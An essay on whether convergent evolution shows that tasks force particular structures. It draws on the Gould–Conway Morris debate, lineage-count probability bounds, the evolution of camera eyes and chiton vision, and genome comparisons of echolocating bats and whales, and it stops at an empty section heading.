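# Convergent evolution as evidence that tasks force particular structures

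## What repeated evolution could prove

Convergent evolution is the separate origin of similar traits in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. Dolphins, which are mammals, and ichthyosaurs, which were extinct marine reptiles, both evolved flippers and a streamlined body from ancestors that walked on land. Biologists have long treated such cases as evidence of adaptation, because a trait that evolved twice in the water, such as flippers, probably helps an animal swim. Some go further and infer that the task leaves few options, so nearly anything that has to swim fast will end up with much the same shape. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers draw a similar inference when separately evolved brains, or separately trained artificial neural networks, have similar internal patterns of activity.

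The strong form of the claim that tasks force particular structures is structural necessity, which means that any system able to do a given task, or nearly any that selection can reach, must have a given structure. Repeated evolution looks like good evidence for this because the repeats resemble runs of an experiment. Whether that comparison is apt depends on why the structure kept appearing.

### Inheritance, convergence and natural experiments

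Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. The three elephant species all have trunks because their common ancestor had one, so they count as one origin of the trunk. Convergence is similarity that arose separately, like the flippers of dolphins and ichthyosaurs. Parallelism is convergence in which the separate origins use the same inherited developmental machinery. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, give the example of the stickleback, a small fish that has repeatedly lost much of its pelvic armour in isolated glacial lakes. The losses happened separately, but they involved switching off the same gene, Pitx1, which controls pelvic fin development.

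Biologists differ in what they call convergence. Losos (2011), in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*, uses the term for every independent origin of a similar trait, partly because it is hard to say what counts as the same developmental pathway. A published tally of convergences may therefore mix cases with very different causes.

A natural experiment is a naturally occurring comparison between cases that differ in the factor of interest, with other relevant factors controlled or independent. For example, when a volcano destroys the life on an isolated island, ecologists can watch plants and animals recolonise it and compare the result with other islands. In convergent evolution, the lineages share a task but differ in ancestry. If the same structure appears regardless of ancestry, the task seems to be the cause. This inference holds only if the ancestries differ in ways that could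 have produced the structure, which separate origins alone do not guarantee.

### Gould's replay and Conway Morris's reply

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to some point in the past, erasing everything that followed, and letting it run again. He expected evolution to take a very different course on any rerun. His main case was the Cambrian period, about half a billion years ago, when most of the major animal groups appeared alongside many odd forms that soon died out. He argued that no biologist at the time could have predicted the survivors from their anatomy. If survival was nearly random, and all later animals are variations on the survivors' body plans, a different set of survivors would have led to different animals.

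Palaeontologists have since reclassified many of the oddities as early relatives of living groups, so some of Gould's examples no longer work. Powell and Mariscal think this doesn't change the dispute. The opposing view, that the better designs won, also depends on there having been a wide range of early designs for selection to act on.

*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) notes that Gould sometimes described replaying the tape of life from identical conditions and sometimes from conditions with a trivial change. Powell and Mariscal interpret his underlying claim as one about frequency, that most of the interesting outcomes would turn up very rarely across all the ways life could have gone. Predictability is a separate matter, since an observer in the late Cretaceous who saw the asteroid coming might have foreseen the rise of the mammals even though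 it depended on the asteroid.

Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist who had spent decades on the same Cambrian fossils, drew the opposite lesson from the history of life. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that convergence is so common, from molecules to social systems, that evolution has "surprisingly few choices". For example, the frogs of Madagascar match those of Asia habitat by habitat, except for Madagascar's poisonous mantellids, which have no counterpart in Asia but do have one in tropical America, the poison-arrow frogs. According to the University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET*, he also expects any Earth-like planet to evolve shark-like predators, pitcher plants, mangroves and mushrooms.

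A laboratory experiment that bears on both positions comes about as close as anyone has to a real replay of evolution. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone, and researchers have grown them under identical conditions for tens of thousands of generations, freezing samples along the way. Their medium contains citrate, which *E. coli* ordinarily cannot live on when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to do so after more than 31,000 generations, while the other 11 still lacked it after 65,000. Blount restarted the successful population from samples frozen at 16 points in its history, and the ability evolved again only from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier mutation had apparently made the ability easier to evolve.

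Conway Morris accepts the result but calls it "of only parochial relevance". He notes that most other microbes can use citrate, and that wild *E. coli* sometimes acquire the ability through plasmids, small pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria. This is a fair point, but Gould's supporters are asking whether this lineage would evolve the ability again, while Conway Morris is asking whether any lineage would. A structure could meet Conway Morris's standard by evolving somewhere in every replay, even if most lineages with the same task lack it.

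Gould and Conway Morris were also making claims at different levels of detail. Gould conceded that physical law constrains the general form of organisms, and Powell and Mariscal think he would readily have agreed that fast swimmers anywhere will be streamlined. His claim was about the particulars of body plans. Powell and Mariscal reasonably criticize him for dismissing the general regularities as uninteresting without argument. Foote had already argued in *Contingency and Convergence* (1998), a review of Conway Morris's book *The Crucible of Creation*, that the dispute came partly from mixing categories, with one side discussing contingent details and the other discussing inevitable properties.

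### What the reply has to assume

A long list of convergences is not enough to answer Gould. Powell and Mariscal say that the reply depends on three premises. The design problem must be pervasive, so that living things would face it in other histories too. It must have few workable solutions. And selection must be able to reach those solutions whatever body plan and developmental system a lineage has inherited.

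Cases where one of these fails are easy to find. Ant mimicry has evolved more than 70 times in insects and spiders, but the problem it solves exists only where there are ants. Plants nearly everywhere have to cope with animals that eat them, but this problem has several solutions, and Blount and colleagues list thorns, toxins and camouflage among them.

Foote's discussion of whales bears on whether selection can reach a solution. Conway Morris had allowed that whales might be an accident, but held that large, fast filter-feeding animals of some kind were more or less bound to appear. Foote asks why they then took so long. One plausible explanation is that mammals, because of adaptations for suckling, can close off the airway from the mouth and so charge through the water with their mouths open, which would drown a reptile. If this is right, a good way of feeding went unused for a very long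 time because the available marine reptiles could not evolve it. Foote suggests comparing how long conditions have favoured a property with how long the property has existed, and counting a long lag as evidence of contingency.

Experiments show that selection can sometimes override differences in starting point. Blount and colleagues describe a study that took one clone from each of Lenski's 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each, and grew them for 1,000 generations on maltose instead. The clones differed widely in their initial fitness on maltose, but their descendants ended up with nearly equal fitness. Fitness is a lenient measure of convergence, though, because populations can grow equally well while differing in their genes. Across the other experiments of this type, convergence was weaker when the populations had spent longer apart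 or had diverged in more distinct environments.

### Gouldian repetition

Gould's view predicts a good deal of repeated evolution, though critics have often supposed that it rules it out. Related species inherit the same developmental system, which makes some changes easy and others hard, so selection tends to produce the same results again. Gould's example was the maxilliped, a feeding appendage that crustaceans have repeatedly evolved from their front walking legs through the same inherited pathways.

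Powell and Mariscal use the term Gouldian repetition for repeated evolution that results from inherited developmental machinery that could easily have been different. Such cases support none of the premises above, because the problem may arise only for animals with the same body plan, the machinery may itself limit the number of solutions, and lineages without it may be unable to evolve them.

*Anolis* lizards on different Caribbean islands have repeatedly evolved the same set of body types for the same microhabitats. Losos and others presented this pattern in 1998 as evidence against Gould. Powell and Mariscal reject it as a test because the populations, though separated by sea, all started with nearly the same developmental system, so comparing the islands does not isolate the variable that matters. Blount, Lenski and Losos have since moved closer to this view. They report that close relatives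 evolve the same traits more often than distant ones do, and they allow that evolution may be deterministic within a group and contingent between groups.

A trait can evolve repeatedly without being selected for. Losos explains that the number of toes a salamander has depends partly on the number of cells in its limb bud. Species that evolved smaller bodies or larger cells had fewer cells in the bud, and many of them went from five toes to four. A biologist who looked only at the toes might look for a task that having four toes serves.

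Shared machinery does not prove Gould right either. The hammerhead ribozyme, an RNA molecule that cuts itself, has evolved many times, quite possibly because the way RNA sequences map onto shapes makes it likely to arise. Powell and Mariscal do not call this Gouldian, because the bias may have nothing to do with the accidents of one lineage. Losos adds that a gene shared by two origins of a trait did not necessarily limit the outcome, because the trait might be the best one available anyway. He proposes breeding or engineering the variants that did not evolve and measuring how well they work.

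For most traits, nobody has established independence directly, so biologists use distance in the family tree as a stand-in. This is a rough guide because very distantly related lineages sometimes use the same inherited genes to build organs that evolved separately, which is called deep homology. The standard example is Pax6, a gene active in eye development in both vertebrates and insects.

### Independence, specificity and scope

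Powell and Mariscal grade each convergence on independence, specificity and scope. Independence is how little developmental machinery the separate origins share. Specificity is how detailed the similarity is. For example, blubber is a more specific trait than insulation. Scope is how common the conditions for the trait are, and the rarest condition limits it.

They contrast beetle-pollinated flowers with streamlined bodies. Flowers specialised for pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, but they depend on beetles, which are, as far as anyone knows, an accident of life on this planet. A streamlined body needs only a fluid to move through and enough internal structure to hold a shape, and these conditions probably exist wherever complex life lives in water. A few independent origins of streamlining are therefore better evidence of what a task requires than dozens of origins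 of beetle-pollinated flowers.

Streamlining does badly on specificity, however. A squid and a shark both taper at the ends but share little else except a camera-type eye. The closer resemblance among dolphins, ichthyosaurs and perhaps fish is confined to vertebrates, whose shared body plan could explain it. The more loosely a trait is described, the more reliably it recurs, until the regularity is as trivial as "animals in the sea can move". Powell and Mariscal offer no rule for how specific a trait must be before its recurrence counts against Gould, and the answer can depend on how specifically the trait is described. They place image-forming eyes among the strongest cases because eyes do fairly well on all three measures, but they do not call even that evidence decisive.

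### Sufficient, usual or necessary

The argument with Gould is about whether an outcome would happen again. Structural necessity is the stronger claim that no other structure could do the task. It is easily confused with two other claims, that the structure can do the task and that lineages taking up the task usually evolve it.

Woodpeckers get grubs out of dead wood with a hammering beak and a long, bristly tongue. One woodpecker is enough to show that this equipment suffices. To show that it is the usual outcome, a biologist would need to know how many lineages have taken to eating grubs from inside wood and what share of them evolved a similar beak and tongue. No number of woodpeckers could establish that the equipment is necessary. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, is enough on its own to refute that claim, because it does the same job with chisel-like teeth and a long, flexible finger.

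Failures to converge matter more to a claim of necessity than to the case against Gould. Powell and Mariscal note that most lineages with simple eyespots never evolved an eye with a lens, and they correctly argue that this does little to defend Gould's thesis. A strong version of that thesis says that no important and specific outcome is robustly repeatable, so a handful of genuine convergences can still count against it, even among many failures. The claim that a task forces a particular structure is refuted if a lineage does the task with a different structure, but a lineage that never took up the task is irrelevant.

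A mathematical proof can sometimes show directly that a task requires a particular structure. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved the good regulator theorem, which states that the simplest regulator that keeps a system's outcomes as predictable as possible must act as a function of the system's state. This is what they meant by the regulator "being a model" of the system. The proof covers every regulator that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has built, while a count of how often a structure appears in nature covers only the lineages that happened to evolve.

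### From a count of origins to a probability

When every lineage that takes up a task evolves the same structure, we can calculate a lower bound on the probability of evolving it. Suppose each lineage has the same probability *p* of evolving the structure, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* lineages evolve it is then *p*ⁿ. The 95% lower bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%, because any smaller *p* would make the observed result too unlikely. The bound is therefore 0.05^(1/*n*).

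For five lineages out of five, the bound is 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%. For two out of two, it is about 22%. So even if five out of five independent lineages have the structure, nearly half of all lineages could manage the task without it. Raising the bound to 95% takes 59 independent lineages without an exception, and raising it to 99% takes 299.

Real lineages share ancestry, so some of the same causes shape what they evolve. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, whose answers provide less information than those of the same number of strangers. They usually correct for this by replacing the number of outcomes, *n*, with an effective number, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation between outcomes. If shared causes correlate the five outcomes at 0.5, the five lineages count as only 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent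 lineages, and the lower bound drops from 55% to about 17%.

| Lineages, all with the structure | Lower bound if independent | Effective number at correlation 0.5 | Lower bound at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 1.3 | 11% |
| 5 | 55% | 1.7 | 17% |
| 20 | 86% | 1.9 | 21% |
| 70 | 96% | 2.0 | 22% |

The values in the last column hardly change. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective number cannot exceed 2, however many origins biologists find, so the bound cannot exceed about 22%. Powell and Mariscal make the same point without the arithmetic, saying that we learn very little from the number of repetitions alone until someone has worked out their causes.

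These figures are an illustration. The correction is crude for so few cases, and a single correlation cannot describe lineages that vary in how closely they are related. The calculation also assumes a complete record of lineages that took up the task but lack the structure, which, as Blount and colleagues note, biologists rarely have. Above all, the correlation is rarely known. Geneticists can disable a shared gene to see whether the feature depends on it, and Powell and Mariscal regard such studies as the most direct check on independence. But such a result identifies one shared cause and does not give a value for *r*.

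## Anatomy and development of eyes

Humans and octopuses both have camera eyes, in which a single lens focuses an image onto the retina, a sheet of light-sensitive cells. *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* notes that their last common ancestor had no image-forming eye. Textbooks therefore use the pair as a standard example of convergence. But vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) also share Pax6, a gene that helps start eye development. If the two groups inherited much of the eye from that ancestor, their resemblance is weaker evidence that vision requires this structure.

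### The camera eye part by part

In a vertebrate embryo, the retina grows out of the brain, and when it reaches the skin it induces the skin to form a lens. A cephalopod embryo makes the whole eye by folding its skin inwards several times. The two retinas also face opposite ways. Light entering a squid's eye falls directly on the photoreceptors, the cells that detect it, and the nerve fibres leave from behind. In vertebrates, light first crosses several layers of other cells. The nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which causes the blind spot. The extra layers of cells process the image before it goes to the brain. A squid's retina has a single type of photoreceptor and pigmented support cells, and most of the processing happens in the brain.

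Photoreceptors detect light with proteins called opsins, which sit in the cell membrane, so each cell needs a large area of membrane to hold enough of them. The rods and cones of vertebrates get this area by expanding a cilium, a hair-like projection of the cell, so biologists call them ciliary photoreceptors. Cephalopod photoreceptors, which are called rhabdomeric, instead grow tiny, densely packed, finger-like folds. The two types use different branches of the opsin family and have opposite electrical responses to light. Light reduces the flow of sodium into a rod but increases the flow into a squid's photoreceptor.

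Cephalopod and vertebrate lenses both consist mostly of transparent proteins called crystallins, a group defined by function that includes several unrelated proteins. The main squid crystallins are related to an enzyme that breaks down toxins, while one of the main vertebrate families is related to proteins that protect cells from heat. Cephalopods focus by moving the lens, while humans change its shape. Most fish also move the lens, so this difference is partly between eyes that work in water and eyes that work in air.

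| Part | Vertebrates | Octopuses and squid | Inherited or separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue of origin | Retina from brain, lens from skin | Retina and lens from skin | Separate |
| Direction of retina | Photoreceptors behind other cells | Photoreceptors in front | Separate |
| Main photoreceptors and opsins | Ciliary | Rhabdomeric | Both kinds probably inherited, with a different one in the main role |
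| Lens proteins | Several families, one related to heat-protection proteins | Mostly relatives of a detoxifying enzyme | Separate |
| Focusing | Lens changes shape in mammals, moves in most fish | Lens moves | Separate |
| Gene that helps to start eye development | Pax6 | Pax6 | Inherited |

According to *Remnants of ancestral larval eyes in an eyeless mollusk*, the last common ancestor of the bilaterians (the large group that includes vertebrates, insects and molluscs) probably had several opsins, including a ciliary and a rhabdomeric one. It probably also had simple cup-shaped eyes made of photoreceptors and shading pigment. An animal can use such an eye to detect roughly where light is coming from, but the eye cannot form a useful image.

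Some of the chemistry of the squid eye is older than the eye. When an opsin absorbs light, the small retinal molecule attached to it changes shape, and the cell has to change it back before the opsin can work again. Cephalopods do this using a protein called retinochrome. *The rhodopsin-retinochrome system for retinal re-isomerization predates the origin of cephalopod eyes* traces the system to earlier molluscs.

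The common ancestor could detect light and perhaps roughly sense its direction, and each lineage added its own optics. Both lineages apparently inherited both kinds of photoreceptor, but their retinas came to rely on different ones. Since both ended up with good vision, forming an image does not require a particular kind of photoreceptor.

### How many times eyes evolved

The number of separate origins depends on what counts as an eye. If any cell with a light-sensitive pigment counts, there may be only one origin. Powell and Mariscal mention accounts that trace animal photoreceptors back to a light-sensitive cyanobacterium that the ancestors of animals and plants took in. For patches of photoreceptors with some pigment, a common estimate is 40 to 65 origins. That estimate is hard to reconcile with an ancestor that already had pigmented cups, unless many lineages lost them and later evolved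 new ones. Eyes that can distinguish light from directions a few degrees apart occur in only about six of the thirty-odd animal phyla.

Counting eye origins by phylum misses repeated origins within a phylum. In *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes Reveals Extensive Differences in Expression*, Picciani, Berger and colleagues (2025) report at least nine origins in cnidarians alone, the phylum that includes jellyfish and corals. Camera-type eyes have evolved in vertebrates, arthropods, molluscs and cnidarians, and Powell and Mariscal also include some single-celled organisms. Those organisms have a lens and a light-sensitive layer inside one cell, so genes that control how tissues form an eye cannot explain their resemblance to animal eyes.

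Molluscs have the most varied eyes of any phylum, which shows that lineages that inherit the same machinery for building eyes can still evolve different designs. *Do you see what I see?*, a study of the eyes of a clam, lists pits that only detect light and shade, pinhole eyes, compound eyes in some ark clams, and eyes that form an image with a mirror. Even among cephalopods, not all have camera eyes. The nautilus is fairly closely related to squid, but *Transcriptome Analysis of Nautilus and Pygmy Squid Developing Eye* (Sousounis, Ogura and Tsonis, 2013) notes that it has a pinhole eye with no lens or cornea.

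### Pax6 and the case for a single origin

The strongest evidence that eyes have one origin came from fruit flies. Flies with a defective copy of *eyeless*, their version of Pax6, have small eyes or none. Mice with a defective Pax6 also have reduced eyes, and people with one faulty copy often lack an iris. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring tested whether the gene could start an eye outside its normal place. A fly larva has small pockets of cells that become the adult's wings, legs, antennae and eyes. The team engineered flies that switched on *eyeless* in pockets that normally become other body parts.

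The adult flies grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae, with properly formed facets and a full set of photoreceptors. Repeating the procedure with the mouse version of the gene also produced extra eyes, which were the compound eyes of a fly.

Gehring called Pax6 a master control gene and concluded that all animal eyes descend from one prototype. In 1999 he and Kazuho Ikeo argued that cephalopod and vertebrate eyes had diverged from a single ancestral eye controlled by Pax6. They imagined the prototype as little more than a photoreceptor and a pigment cell. In their account, different lineages then evolved different eyes as further genes were added to the pathway between Pax6 at the start and opsin at the end.

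Even if all eyes descend from a common prototype, that prototype may have been only a photoreceptor with a pigment cell. The lens, cornea and layered retina would then have come later, and could have evolved separately in each lineage. Much of the disagreement over whether eyes evolved once or many times is therefore about whether the prototype counts as an eye.

Neil Shubin, Cliff Tabin and Sean Carroll coined the term deep homology in 1997 and discussed eyes in a 2009 review. They proposed that the common ancestor had only photoreceptors and the genes that controlled their development, and that different lineages later reused those genes to build more elaborate organs. This would explain why the lineages share genes even though their ancestor had no complex eye.

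The experiment with mouse Pax6 in flies supports this account, because the gene started whatever eye-building process the fly's other genes specified. If Pax6 carried the instructions for a camera eye, the flies should have grown something like one. Squid, scallops and abalone also express Pax6, although squid have camera eyes, scallops have mirror eyes and abalone have open cups. Even the nematode *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with no eyes, has a version of the gene that helps shape its head.

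Something like the fly experiment may also have happened in nature. The larvae of *Leptochiton asellus*, a small armoured mollusc, have eyespots in the middle of the body, well behind the usual position for eyes. *Posterior eyespots in larval chitons have a molecular identity* reports that the photoreceptors and pigment cells in these eyespots closely match those of ordinary head eyes in the genes they express, and suggests that the larvae build copies of an ancestral head eye in a new place. Whether this counts as a new origin is another matter of definition, but it would let eyes multiply with very little independent invention.

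Powell and Mariscal accept that Pax6's position at the start of eye development is probably a historical accident. They deny that this makes eyes a case of Gouldian repetition, because that would require the inherited machinery to cause the features that make the eyes alike, and Pax6 does not specify those features. This is a good answer for Pax6, but Pax6 is only one gene in a large inherited network, and the argument does not settle how much the rest of that network determines an eye's form.

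### Genes active in octopus and human eyes

In *Comparative Analysis of Gene Expression for Convergent Evolution of Camera Eye*, Ogura, Ikeo and Gojobori (2004) sequenced 16,432 RNA fragments from genes active in octopus eyes and reduced them to 2,824 distinct sequences. Of these, 1,052 matched known proteins. They compared the 1,052 with 13,303 sequences from human eyes and found matches for 729, or 69.3%.

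As a control, they compared the octopus genes with those expressed in human connective tissue, including fat, bone and muscle. Using one database for both tissues, they found 162 matches in the human eye and only 44 in connective tissue. They also found relatives of 1,019 of the 1,052 genes in the genomes of vertebrates and other distant groups, which implies that the common ancestor had those genes. They concluded that camera eyes converged because both lineages started with the same large set of genes and used it in similar ways.

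The 69.3% overlap depends heavily on how many human sequences were compared. It was only 15% with the 3,809 eye sequences in the single database. If the 13,303 sequences in the full set each represent a different gene, they cover about two-thirds of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes. Ogura and colleagues found human counterparts for 879 of the octopus genes, so a random two-thirds of human genes would match about 585 of them. In that case, most of the 729 matches can be explained without any connection to eyes.

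The comparison with connective tissue is better evidence, but the eye sample was larger, with 3,809 sequences against 2,430. If matches rise in proportion to sample size, the difference shrinks from nearly fourfold to a little over twofold. A retina is also full of nerve cells, while fat and bone contain few, so some of the shared genes may be ones that any nervous tissue uses. Human brain tissue would have been a stricter control.

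Even a large overlap in genes would not show that the common ancestor had a camera eye, because a gene can be older than the organ that now uses it. Of the 1,019 ancestral genes, 714 also have relatives in nematodes, and Ogura and colleagues acknowledge that many of them could serve other organs. They found 14 genes that occur in octopuses and every vertebrate they examined but not in insects, worms or sea squirts, and at least five of these are known to work in camera eyes. They suggest that animals without camera eyes lost genes they no longer needed. But nematodes and insects have lost many genes of all kinds, so some genes would show this pattern anyway.

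Later studies used comparisons better suited to finding what is special about an eye. Yoshida and Ogura (2011), in *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye*, compared the eyes of three cephalopods with those of three other molluscs and found 5,707 genes that may be specific to the cephalopod camera eye. Picciani and colleagues compared tissue with and without eyes in three jellyfish species from lineages that evolved eyes separately. The genes active in the eye-bearing tissue were mostly different in each lineage. Differences in the complexity of these eyes could explain some of this, but the result shows that eyes can evolve repeatedly without reusing many of the same genes.

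### Two kinds of vision in chitons

Gene lists cannot show whether a lineage's history steered it towards one kind of eye, but chitons come closer to an experimental test. These flattened molluscs live on rocks under eight overlapping shell plates. All of them have aesthetes, microscopic sense organs embedded in the shell, some of which probably respond to light but do not provide vision. Some chitons have also evolved either hundreds of shell eyes, each with a retina and a lens made of shell material, or thousands of much smaller eyespots attached to the aesthetes. Computer models and behavioural tests indicate that both systems let the animal see where things are.

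In 2024, Varney, Speiser and colleagues published the most complete family tree of chitons so far, dated with fossils, in *A morphological basis for path-dependent evolution of visual systems*. They found that vision evolved four separate times, twice as shell eyes and twice as eyespots. One group evolved shell eyes between 250 and 200 million years ago and another between 150 and 100 million years ago, which makes these the youngest camera-type eyes known. The eyespots in the genus *Chiton* are younger still and evolved within about seven million years.

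Whether a chiton lineage evolved eyespots or shell eyes is related to the number of slits in its shell plates. In most chitons, nerves from the sense organs leave each plate through slits along its edge. All the species with eyespots had 14 to 21 slits in the front plate, while most of those with shell eyes had 10 or fewer. Varney and colleagues argue that the number of slits was a critical junction, an earlier change that committed a lineage to one of two routes. This is path dependence, in which earlier changes limit what can evolve next.

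The argument requires the extra slits to have evolved before the eyespots. They apparently did in the lineage leading to *Chiton*. Its relatives *Radsia* and *Sypharochiton* have 13 to 16 slits and no eyespots, and one *Chiton* species has 14 slits and no eyespots. The reconstructed ancestor of all three genera had about 12 or 13 slits and no eyespots. In the other lineage with eyespots, every living species examined so far has them, so there is no relative without eyespots to compare. The number of slits in that lineage could have increased after the eyespots evolved, to make room for the extra nerves.

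Four origins are also very few. If eyespots had evolved in two of the four lineages at random, the chance that both would be the ones with many slits is one in six. The study plotted 37 species and found a clear gap between the two systems, but most of those species inherited their system from a shared ancestor, so they are not 37 independent cases. The anatomy supports the argument better than the count does. Thousands of eyespots need many exits for their nerves, which is a reason chitons with few slits would not evolve them. It is less clear why a plate with many slits could not carry shell eyes.

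Varney and colleagues contrast their findings with Conway Morris's view that lineages converge on the best solution to a problem. Four chiton lineages evolved vision, as he would expect, but they evolved two different visual systems. Which system a lineage evolved apparently depended on a shell feature that was unrelated to vision when it changed. The lineages had very similar bodies and habitats, and species with different systems can live on the same rock. In *Anolis* lizards, the shared starting point made it hard to tell whether habitat or inheritance had caused the repeated body types, whereas in chitons a shared starting point still allowed two outcomes.

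### A retina from a single median eye

In February 2026 George Kafetzis, Michael Bok, Tom Baden and Dan-Eric Nilsson proposed in *Current Biology* that the vertebrate retina comes from an eye in the middle of the head, which would make vertebrate and octopus eyes even less alike in origin. They note that rods and cones are ciliary, whereas the paired eyes on the sides of the head in most other bilaterians use rhabdomeric photoreceptors. However, the vertebrate retina's ganglion, amacrine and horizontal cells, which process signals from the rods and cones, seem to descend from rhabdomeric photoreceptors.

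The preprint *A median eye origin of the vertebrate retina explains its unique circuitry* makes the same argument and sets out a possible sequence. An ancestor of the vertebrates began burrowing and filtering food from the water, and lost its paired eyes. It kept a light-sensitive organ in the middle of its head that already contained both kinds of photoreceptor. When later descendants became active swimmers, parts of this organ moved to the sides and became the retinas of two new eyes. Another part became the pineal gland, which makes the hormone melatonin and helps regulate sleep. SciTechDaily's *Humans Owe Their Eyes to a Tiny One-Eyed Cyclops* quotes Nilsson as saying the one-eyed ancestor lived about 600 million years ago.

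Zimmer (2026), reporting on the work for the *New York Times*, rightly calls it a hypothesis, because soft animals of that age rarely fossilised and the evidence comes from comparing cells and genes in living species. But the idea explains two odd features together, the ciliary photoreceptors and the retina's origin in the brain.

If this hypothesis is correct, the paired eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods did not evolve from one ancestral pair. That would count against a simple version of Gehring's single prototype and make the two camera eyes more independent than their adult anatomy suggests. They would still be only partly independent, because both lineages would have inherited Pax6 and both kinds of photoreceptor from their common ancestor.

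### Complex eyes given photoreception

Powell and Mariscal conclude that complex eyes are robustly repeatable if photoreception, the ability to detect light, already exists. They leave open whether photoreception itself would evolve again. Later evidence, particularly the multiple origins in jellyfish and chitons, mostly supports their conclusion about complex eyes, but it needs to be narrowed in a few ways.

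If the bilaterian ancestor had pigmented cups and a set of genes for building them, vertebrates, squid and spiders all started with more than the ability to detect light. Jellyfish split off before that ancestor, so they are a better test of convergence, although they too inherited opsins. Single-celled organisms with camera-type eyes are the best evidence that such eyes can evolve without the machinery animals use to build them, but they are a very small sample.

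Different lineages have also evolved different ways to form images, including single lenses (as in the camera eye), mirrors and arrays of facets. Inherited anatomy seems to have influenced which design evolved, at least in chitons. Optics limits the workable designs, as a later section explains, but more than one design works. The evidence therefore favours the claim that animals will repeatedly evolve some organ that forms images, but counts against the stronger claim that vision forces one particular organ.

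Nor does repeatable mean usual. Most animal phyla have no eye that forms a sharp image, and most chitons get by with aesthetes alone.

Photoreception can mean detecting light at all or having a cell that can serve vision. Plants detect light with several proteins unrelated to opsins, the proteins that animal vision relies on, so simple light detection has almost certainly evolved more than once. Nobody knows how likely it was that a protein so well suited to vision would evolve. *Remnants of ancestral larval eyes in an eyeless mollusk* notes that for most bilaterians it is also still unclear whether photoreceptors in different groups are homologous or convergent. In some chiton larvae, a single photoreceptor has both cilia and microvilli, the finger-like folds typical of rhabdomeric cells.

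Powell and Mariscal are right that a single origin would not prove photoreception to be a fluke. They point out that rhodopsin, the opsin-based pigment in photoreceptors, can trigger a response to a single photon, which suggests strong selection towards an optimum that is hard to reach. Also, once the ancestors of animals had opsins, their descendants had little need to evolve a replacement, so the lack of a second origin is only weak evidence that the first was unlikely.

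## Genome comparisons of echolocating mammals

Bats and toothed whales (the group that includes dolphins and sperm whales) navigate and hunt by echolocation, making sounds and listening for the echoes. The two groups evolved this ability separately, so biologists can compare their genomes to see whether the same amino acid changes occurred in both. Finding the same changes in hundreds of genes would suggest that there are few genetic ways to evolve echolocation. In 2013 a team reported shared changes on roughly this scale. Two other teams then compared bats with cows, which do not echolocate, and found as much similarity as between bats and toothed whales.

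### Echolocation and the inner ear

Toothed whales emit high-frequency clicks, and most echolocating bats produce ultrasonic calls with the larynx. Both need to hear faint echoes at very high frequencies. In the mammalian inner ear, inner hair cells turn vibrations into nerve signals, while outer hair cells amplify them and sharpen the ear's tuning. Magpali, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular evolution of toothed whale genes reveals adaptations to echolocating*, attribute this amplification to prestin, a protein in the outer hair cells. Prestin changes shape when the voltage across the cell membrane changes, which makes the cell lengthen and shorten in time with the sound.

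Echolocators did not have to evolve prestin from scratch. The protein is common across mammals, and people with certain mutations in it lose their high-frequency hearing, according to Discover's *great minds think alike bats and dolphins evolved same gene for echolocation*.

### The number of origins

Biologists disagree about how many times bats evolved echolocation. Horseshoe bats echolocate, but they are more closely related to Old World fruit bats, most of which do not, than to most other echolocating bats. Either echolocation evolved separately on the two main branches of the bat family tree, or the ancestor of all bats had it and the fruit bats lost it.

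Xu (2021), in *Genome-wide convergent analyses and transgenic evidence reveal a single origin*, tried to settle whether the ancestor of all bats echolocated by comparing dolphins with reconstructed bat ancestors. When two lineages have both changed the amino acid at the same position in a protein, the changes are convergent if they produced the same amino acid and divergent if they produced different ones. Between dolphins and the ancestor of all bats, the analysis found 16 convergent and 14 divergent sites in 104 hearing genes, compared with 432 and 1,101 in about 11,000 other genes. The high proportion of convergent sites in hearing genes suggests that the ancestor already echolocated. However, this reasoning assumes that echolocation leaves a recognisable mark on hearing genes, so shared changes used to date the origin of echolocation cannot also count as independent evidence that echolocation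 requires them.

Echolocation therefore evolved two or three times across bats and toothed whales. It may also have evolved in the common shrew, which twitters at high frequencies and uses the echoes to orient itself at close range. In *Evidence of Echolocation in the Common Shrew from Molecular Convergence*, Chai, Tian and colleagues (2020) examined 11 hearing genes and found 13 changes that the shrew shares with bats and dolphins, only one of them in prestin.

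These numbers are too small to support a strong claim of necessity. Even if three fully independent origins all shared a feature, the lower bound on the probability of evolving it would be only 37%.

### Prestin puts dolphins among the bats

In 2010 two teams independently found that a family tree built from prestin sequences misplaces dolphins. Dolphins are close relatives of cows, but the tree in *Convergent sequence evolution between echolocating bats and dolphins* (2010) groups them with echolocating bats. Stephen Rossiter, who was on one of the teams, told The Scientist in *Sonar links bats and whales* that he would never have imagined convergence to such an extent.

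An error, such as a sample mix-up, could have produced the same grouping. But a mix-up would have affected all three letters of the codons, the DNA triplets that code for amino acids. Lee and Hiller (2017), in *Genome-Wide Screens for Molecular Convergent Evolution in Mammals*, explain that the first two letters of prestin's codons group the echolocators together, while the third letters, which can often change without altering the amino acid, recover the accepted family tree.

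Fukushima and Pollock (2023) developed a general measure of protein convergence in *Detecting macroevolutionary genotype–phenotype associations using error-corrected rates of protein convergence*. They divide the rate of convergence in DNA changes that alter the protein by the rate in changes that do not, which largely cancels out errors in the family tree. By this measure, prestin's convergence still stood out in echolocators and was lower in their closest non-echolocating relatives.

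### Rebuilding the prestin of extinct whales

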